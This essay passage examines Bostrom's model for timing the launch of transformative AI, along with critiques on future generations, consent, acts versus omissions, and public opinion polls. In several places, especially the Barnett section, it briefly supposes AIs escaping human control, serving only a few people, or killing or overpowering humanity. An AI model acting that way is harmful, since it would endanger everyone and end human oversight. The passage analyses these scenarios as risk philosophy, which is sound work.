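Bostrom drew many critical replies on LessWrong. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. He also expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up AI, despite its disclaimers. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, did read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that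 it might be part of a more complicated correct view, so its implications are worth working out separately.

Oliver Habryka was harsher, comparing the standard to that of someone who doesn't care how many others he kills to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. He also thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life.

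Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave later generations with debts. In his view, they act more like they are helping existing citizens than treating all possible future people equally. Another commenter supported him by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest way didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad.

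Habryka has the stronger argument in this exchange. The model gives no weight to future people, which is very different from giving them less weight than people alive today. Someone can think human extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths without weighing all possible people equally.

Even moderate concern for future generations changes the model's launch dates. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk drops from 19% to about 6%.

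Much of the loss of 112 expected years comes from the inflated death rate. With a constant rate of 0.76%, entirely selfish people would wait about 11 years too.

The concern can also go directly into the timing rule. Suppose a person values humanity's survival W times as much as her own long life after a successful launch. Ignoring background risk, her cutoff is

q = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + k × (1 + W))

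If she values the two equally, W is 1 and the cutoff falls from 19% to about 10% with Bostrom's death rate, or from 6% to about 3% with the actual death rate.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that launch risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. The reader who recalculated the model noticed that, under this definition, a launch could pass the first test even though almost everyone would call it monstrous. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years, average remaining life would be 42 years, two more than without it.

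The reader argued that the original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors of the certain killing could rebuild, but a failed gamble would leave nobody alive.

Bostrom replied that the test identifies only the conditions under which launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance. He also noted that the certain killing would be fair in advance if a lottery chose the victims, but the outcome would be extremely unequal.

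These replies about the certain killing are reasonable, but they don't make the gamble more attractive. The reader pointed out that the problem also affects the timing model. Under the model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. Judged by average life expectancy alone, launching then is as good as a launch that is certain to kill about a third of humanity.

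The surgery analogy hides this problem, because a patient risks only her own life and agrees to the operation first.

### Outcomes worse than death

The models include only two outcomes, success and death. A commenter called cousin_it objected that superintelligence could leave large numbers of people in servitude they could never escape. He thought this especially likely if powerful people got an AI to obey only them. Others replied that the rich would have no economic need for servants once machines did everything better. He answered that some people enjoy dominating others whether or not they profit from it.

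One reader supposed that Bostrom had excluded fates worse than death because he considered them arcane. That would be a strange way to classify them, since people already suffer such fates, and medicine that could keep someone healthy for 1,400 years could also keep a prisoner alive that long.

As in Binder's model, the cutoff halves if a failed launch is on average as bad as a successful one is good. It falls from 19% to a little over 9%, or from 6% to 3% with the actual death rate. If only a tenth of failures are that bad and the rest simply kill everyone, the cutoff falls by about a tenth.

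The cutoff could also be higher. Bostrom thinks even a 100% chance of misalignment could be tolerable for people alive today if a superintelligence with the wrong goals spared them and gave them long, pleasant lives. So whether the true cutoff is above or below his depends on how an AI that escaped human control, or served only a few people, would treat everyone else.

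## Whether inaction is judged by a different standard

Bostrom's model gives a death from old age during a delay the same weight as a death in a failed AI launch. Several of his critics think this is a moral mistake. People who want faster AI progress have the opposite complaint, that almost everyone judges the harm of delaying AI more leniently than the harm of deploying it.

This complaint combines two charges. The first is that forecasters estimate how many people AI might kill but not how many would die without it. The second is that people who know both numbers still give less weight to deaths from delay. Somebody should make the missing estimate, but a person who gives some deaths less weight may have a good reason.

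The charge about estimation is mostly fair to forecasters, since none of the exercises described earlier asked about the risk both with and without a deliberate delay. It is unfair to Bostrom, Jones and Clancy, whose models count harm on both sides. AI enthusiasts make the same mistake in reverse. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Slowing AI would lead to deaths if a successful launch would cure many diseases, but each percentage point of launch risk means about 82 million expected deaths, and only about 62 million people die in an ordinary year. So even if AI ended all death on the day of its launch, a year's delay that made the launch one percentage point safer would save lives on balance. "Murder" also implies an intention to kill, which an official who orders a delay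 doesn't have.

### Precaution in both directions

Many environmental rules rest on the precautionary principle. In its strong form, it requires governments to restrict any activity that might cause serious harm, even if scientists haven't shown that it will. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, requiring years of drug testing protects patients from dangerous medicines but lets other patients die waiting for good ones. A government that applied the strong form literally to transformative AI could neither deploy it nor delay it.

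Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He attributes this partly to people feeling a loss more keenly than missing out on an equally large gain. They may therefore worry more about an AI launch that could kill them than about a delay that keeps them from getting cures that don't exist yet.

He still accepts a narrower form of precaution, the "anti-catastrophe principle", for the very worst dangers when nobody can assign them reliable probabilities. Regulators may then guard against the worst outcome, as long as they consider the downsides of doing so and whether their precautions create catastrophic risks of their own. Someone who puts the launch risk at 10% can consistently apply this principle to AI, because published estimates of background risk imply that a ten-year delay adds at most about one percentage point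 to the risk of extinction.

### The reversal test

In a 2006 paper, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. They cite an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate. About 90% of the students declined to swap.

The test applies to anyone who thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. If they can't, they are probably biased. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence, which many people don't want to raise and hardly anyone wants to lower.

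With AI, the quantity is the launch date. People who oppose a year's delay because more people would die should say whether they would prefer to launch a year earlier, and people who oppose rushing should say whether they would prefer to launch a year later. Investment, chip supply and competition between companies set the current pace. Nobody chose it by comparing how many people would die under different launch dates, so it is unlikely to be exactly right.

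Such a coincidence occurs in the ten-year example, where launch risk falls by a little under 7% a year. Suppose companies plan to launch in a year, when the risk will be 10%.

| Chance of reaching a successful launch | Launch now | In one year, as planned | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 89.3% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| Average person alive today | 89.28% | 89.32% | 89.30% |

The average person can oppose both changes without bias, though she has almost nothing at stake in either. On these figures, someone who cares about humanity's survival should want the delay, and would need some other reason to oppose it without bias.

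A forecaster might reasonably object that a deliberate delay has side effects, such as cheating on treaties. Bostrom and Ord devised a second version of their test, the double reversal test, for objections about the difficulty of changing course. Suppose an earthquake damages chip factories and would set AI back by a year, so governments subsidise research to make up the lost time. The factories recover quickly, and if the subsidies continue, AI will arrive a year early. If the forecaster would cancel the subsidies, she must think the original date was better than an earlier one, and she should be able to explain why. The test can expose inconsistent judgments, but it can't establish whether AI should arrive earlier or later.

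### Barnett on a future run by AI

In 2025 Matthew Barnett made a more radical charge, that the usual case for delay assumes a future run by AI would be worthless. "Astronomical Waste" argues that losing the whole future matters far more than reaching it late, and supporters of delay add that waiting lowers the risk from AI. Barnett objects that AIs that killed or overpowered humanity, unlike an asteroid, would leave someone behind. They might go on to settle the galaxy, and vast numbers of them might have lives worth living. He thinks most people who favour delay never argue that such a future would be bad. In his view they simply prefer the human species, a preference that utilitarians usually reject.

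Barnett still regards extinction as terrible for the people it would kill, but he thinks the case for delay looks much weaker if theirs are the only lives at stake. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would lower each person's risk of being killed by AI by one percentage point, but he estimates that about 680 million people, or 8.3% of humanity, would die of ordinary causes in those ten years.

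The figure of 680 million is right only if AI would have prevented all of those deaths from the first day. Middle estimates of the deaths caused by delaying medical progress are 19 to 28 million a year, which would add up to 2.3 to 3.4% of humanity over the pause, still more than 1%. Barnett's conclusion depends more on how much the pause would reduce the risk. One critic agreed with him that a pause is not worthwhile if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future people are given no weight, but expected a notably larger reduction.

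The long-run case for delay requires only that a future run by AI be worse than one run by humans, not that it be worthless. If it would be 90% as good, Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies 10 million years of delay shrinks to one million years, which is still far more than anyone proposes to wait. Once background risk is counted, it matters a great deal whether a future run by AI would be nearly as good as a human one or only half as good. In Binder's example, the risk cutoff was 1% when a failed launch left nothing of value. It rises to about 10% if the AI's future is 90% as good as ours, and to 99% if it is 99% as good, because a pandemic that killed everyone would leave no AI successors.

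Barnett's critics gave two main reasons to expect it to be much worse. The first is that AIs probably won't care about the things people care about. Barnett replied that every generation dies and leaves the world to successors with somewhat different values. His critics answered that our grandchildren will share our genes and much of our culture, which ties their values to ours far more closely than an AI's. One critic also argued that people have obligations to the next generation and no right to trade away its influence. Barnett pointed out that AIs will learn from human writing, so they won't be random minds.

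The other reason is that AIs may not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them might contain no happiness. A critic asked whether a thermostat, or a plant that grows towards the light, has preferences. Barnett thinks companies have strong commercial reasons to build AIs that act like agents with complex goals, and that it is enough for his argument if many of them matter morally. This answers the question about preferences better than the one about experience, because a system could pursue goals very effectively and feel nothing.

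Barnett himself thinks nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours, so people shouldn't assume either. He is right that people who argue for delay should openly defend the premise that it would be worse. But being unsure doesn't mean expecting the two futures to be equally good. An AI that had killed eight billion people to get its way would have shown how little it cared about other minds, which is a reason to worry about how it would treat any minds it created.

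He also doubts that ordinary people care much about the human species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone lives 100 years in a utopia, dies painlessly and is replaced by sentient aliens. In the other, everyone lives two brutal years, dies painfully and is replaced by new humans. He expects most people to choose the utopia. They probably would, but this only shows that they don't put the species above everything else. A fairer comparison would give living people the same lives in both cases and change only who replaces them.

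### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Forecasters can still be charged with weighing deaths from delay differently from deaths from a launch, even if everyone agrees on the estimates. Some replies justify a different weight, such as counting one death from a launch as several from delay. Others justify a different rule, such as a ban on launching without a vote. Still others only identify something that a careful estimate should already include.

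Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. A company that launches a dangerous AI causes deaths, while a company that holds it back only fails to prevent them. In an online argument about Bostrom's paper, one reader replied that anyone who stops a cure from reaching him before his cancer kills him has harmed him, whatever they call it. Another answered that patients sue the factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, not a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure or an agency that turns down her grant. The first reader then compared a government that bans AI development to a gunman who forces a surgeon to stop operating.

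The gunman comparison shows that a ban is more than a failure to help, but the surgeon endangers only a patient who needs the operation. A closer comparison might be a police officer who stops an ambulance from speeding through a crowd. The patient may die because of the officer, yet most people would think the officer was right if the danger to the crowd was serious enough, so the size of the danger matters again.

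For a company, then, it is justified to give more weight to deaths it causes than to deaths it fails to prevent. If one death it causes counts as much as five it fails to prevent, and only people alive today are counted, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers launch risk by 0.15 percentage points. If all deaths count equally, the reduction must be 0.76 points. Both figures assume that AI would end ordinary death at once. An absolute rule against causing deaths would go too far, because it would also forbid driving and the use of vaccines with very rare fatal side effects.

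The distinction between acts and omissions gives a government much less guidance. If it permits a launch, it lets a company cause deaths, and if it forbids one, it blocks treatments that other people were ready to provide. Sunstein and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in a 2005 article on capital punishment that the distinction may not make sense for governments, which always have to choose between policies. This seems too strong, since refusing to fund a project is different from banning it. But a government that allows a launch it could stop can't excuse itself on the grounds that a company carried it out.

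### Whether a delay can be undone

A government can end a delay, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. Waiting therefore has extra value if people might learn something in the meantime, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

This is a good argument from the standpoint of the species, but for someone who dies of cancer during the delay, the harm is irreversible too. Some delays are also hard to end. Biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and American researchers resumed them under official guidelines two years later. But many countries banned human cloning around the turn of the century and still haven't lifted their bans.

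Irreversible harm should not get extra weight, because a calculation that allows people to change their minds later already includes the value of keeping their options open. A separate penalty for irreversibility would count that value twice. The ability to end a delay later doesn't justify the delay if safety doesn't improve and nobody learns anything in the meantime.

### Everyone dying together

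A failed launch of transformative AI could kill about 8.2 billion people, as many as die of ordinary causes in 132 years at the present rate. Many people think the deaths from the launch would be worse, even though the number is the same.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) explains the disagreement by separating the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way, so humanity's disappearance wouldn't be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for instance, thought the difference between killing 99% and 100% of people was far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. The further loss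 might be all the happy people who would have lived, unfinished projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, or the only beings in the universe who can tell right from wrong.

On the equivalence view, which Torres holds, one percentage point of launch risk is about as bad as 1.3 years of ordinary deaths, if each death counts the same. But it may be fairer to count years of life lost. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while a failed launch would also kill children. Unless AI could greatly extend old people's lives, the average victim of a failed launch would lose more years than the average person who dies during a delay. Even someone who sees nothing special about extinction should include this difference in a careful estimate.

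A further-loss view gives extinction extra weight, possibly a great deal, because it counts the lost future as well as the deaths. If the lost future is nine times as bad as the deaths themselves, one percentage point of extinction risk from launching AI is as bad as 13 years of ordinary deaths. But the extra weight applies to extinction from any cause, including an engineered virus that killed everyone during a delay, so a further-loss view gives no reason to judge inaction more leniently than action.

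Unlike ordinary deaths, extinction leaves no mourners, so if grief were the only difference, dying together would be slightly better. Ordinary people's opinions of extinction also depend on what they imagine losing. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, most people did rate extinction as uniquely bad after reading that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future.

### Consent

A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even to save her life. Häggström applies a similar standard to AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) he insisted on informed consent, and in his 2026 reply to Bostrom he calls the lack of any discussion of consent shockingly elitist. He concedes that waiting for everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

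A majority vote is very different from a patient's consent, however. If 60% of people voted to launch, perhaps because they were older or poorer and had more to gain, the other 40% would face the danger against their will. Patients who will die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. Häggström could reply that people have a right not to be put in danger by others, but no equally strong right to other people's inventions. That may be true, but the reply again relies on the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it, and consent adds little to that distinction.

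Consent is more convincing as a rule about who should decide. A few company leaders shouldn't settle a question like this for everyone, even if their arithmetic is right, and neither should people who want a permanent ban. A short pause is easier to justify, since voters could end it later. The hardest part is making consent informed, because voters would need forecasts that compare a launch with a delay, and those are still missing.

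### Who has to prove what

A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and many people think AI companies should have to do the same. The companies know most about their systems, can afford the tests, and have a motive to underestimate the danger because they stand to profit from a launch. These are good practical reasons to make them supply the evidence, but they don't settle how safe a launch has to be.

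Other industries have answered that question with numbers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. When a model can perform some dangerous task, they add safeguards, but they don't say how likely they think a disaster is.

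Applying the nuclear limit to transformative AI would be risky. At the rate of safety progress in the ten-year example, launch risk would take about a century to fall from 10% to one in 10,000. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 90.5% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. That is hardly better than launching immediately (90%) and clearly worse than waiting ten years (94%). With the superforecasters' much lower background risk, waiting a century would lower humanity's chance of survival by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the strict limit would be a good one. A nuclear regulator can set a strict limit without thinking much about the harm from refusing a plant, because electricity is usually available from somewhere else. A regulator of transformative AI would have to estimate the harm from refusal before setting such a limit.

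People who want a long ban should also bear a burden of proof. If they expect useful safety research during the ban, they should be able to say who will do it and how anyone will know whether it is working.

### How much risk the public would accept

Häggström guesses that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse she would accept to live to 1,000, she would think the question was mad. No pollster seems to have asked exactly that, but an Australian survey comes fairly close. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the answers of 933 people:

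- Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
- 80% would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even a 50-year delay had majority support.
- 94% want AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

In Bostrom's simplest model, a person with 40 years left who could gain another 20 should accept a risk of death of up to 33%. Half of these Australians refused even a 1% risk, less than a thirtieth of that, although the question said "catastrophic", which needn't mean that everyone dies. They may care about other people and future generations, or they may not have believed the offer. Only 23% of them trust technology companies to keep AI safe, so some may have assumed the real risk was higher than 1%. People also find small probabilities hard to judge, as the tournament's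 survey of the public showed.

Status quo bias could also explain part of it. A pollster could test this by asking people to imagine that they already have the extra 20 years and a stable climate, thanks to an AI with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that they can remove the danger by giving up both benefits. Anyone who refuses the original bargain and also refuses to undo it probably just prefers whatever they already have.

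The answers about delay are harder to interpret. If a successful AI ended ordinary death, the average person in the world would have a 95% chance of living to see it if it launched immediately at a 5% risk, but only a 92% chance if it launched ten years later at a 0.5% risk. For humanity, waiting raises the chance from 95% to about 98.5%. So the 80% who favoured the delay may have been thinking of humanity, or they may not expect AI to save their own lives. As Noetel describes it, the question includes the gain in safety but not the medical benefits people might lose.

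The comparison with aviation also leaves out the deaths that AI could prevent. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and Noetel says the danger from AI is at least 4,000 times higher, which implies about 600,000 expected deaths a year. Ordinary causes kill about 100 times that many. If AI could prevent even a few per cent of those deaths, a safety standard that delayed it could lead to more deaths than it prevented, at least among people alive today.

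Other surveys make it hard to express separate views on AI's benefits and risks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to rate AI on a scale from 1, "always an opportunity", to 7, "always a risk". Someone who expects AI either to cure cancer or to kill everyone would presumably choose 4, as would someone who expects it to do very little.

American polls from the autumn of 2026 show widespread worry about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% say it is, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. The reversal test mainly challenges the 27%, because the others already want the pace to change. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found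 that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

An online poll that the firm Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September offered the most direct choice between safety and benefits. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 48% of the Americans polled would pause work on more advanced AI because today's systems are already advanced enough, while 31% would continue because of the benefits. Asked about competition with other countries, 43% would accept America falling behind to make AI safer, and 37% would take the risk in order to lead. Neither a pause nor a continued race had the solid majority that Häggström wants before anyone launches a superintelligence, and the poll covered only one rich country. People in poorer countries, who have more to gain from better medicine and faster growth, might answer differently.
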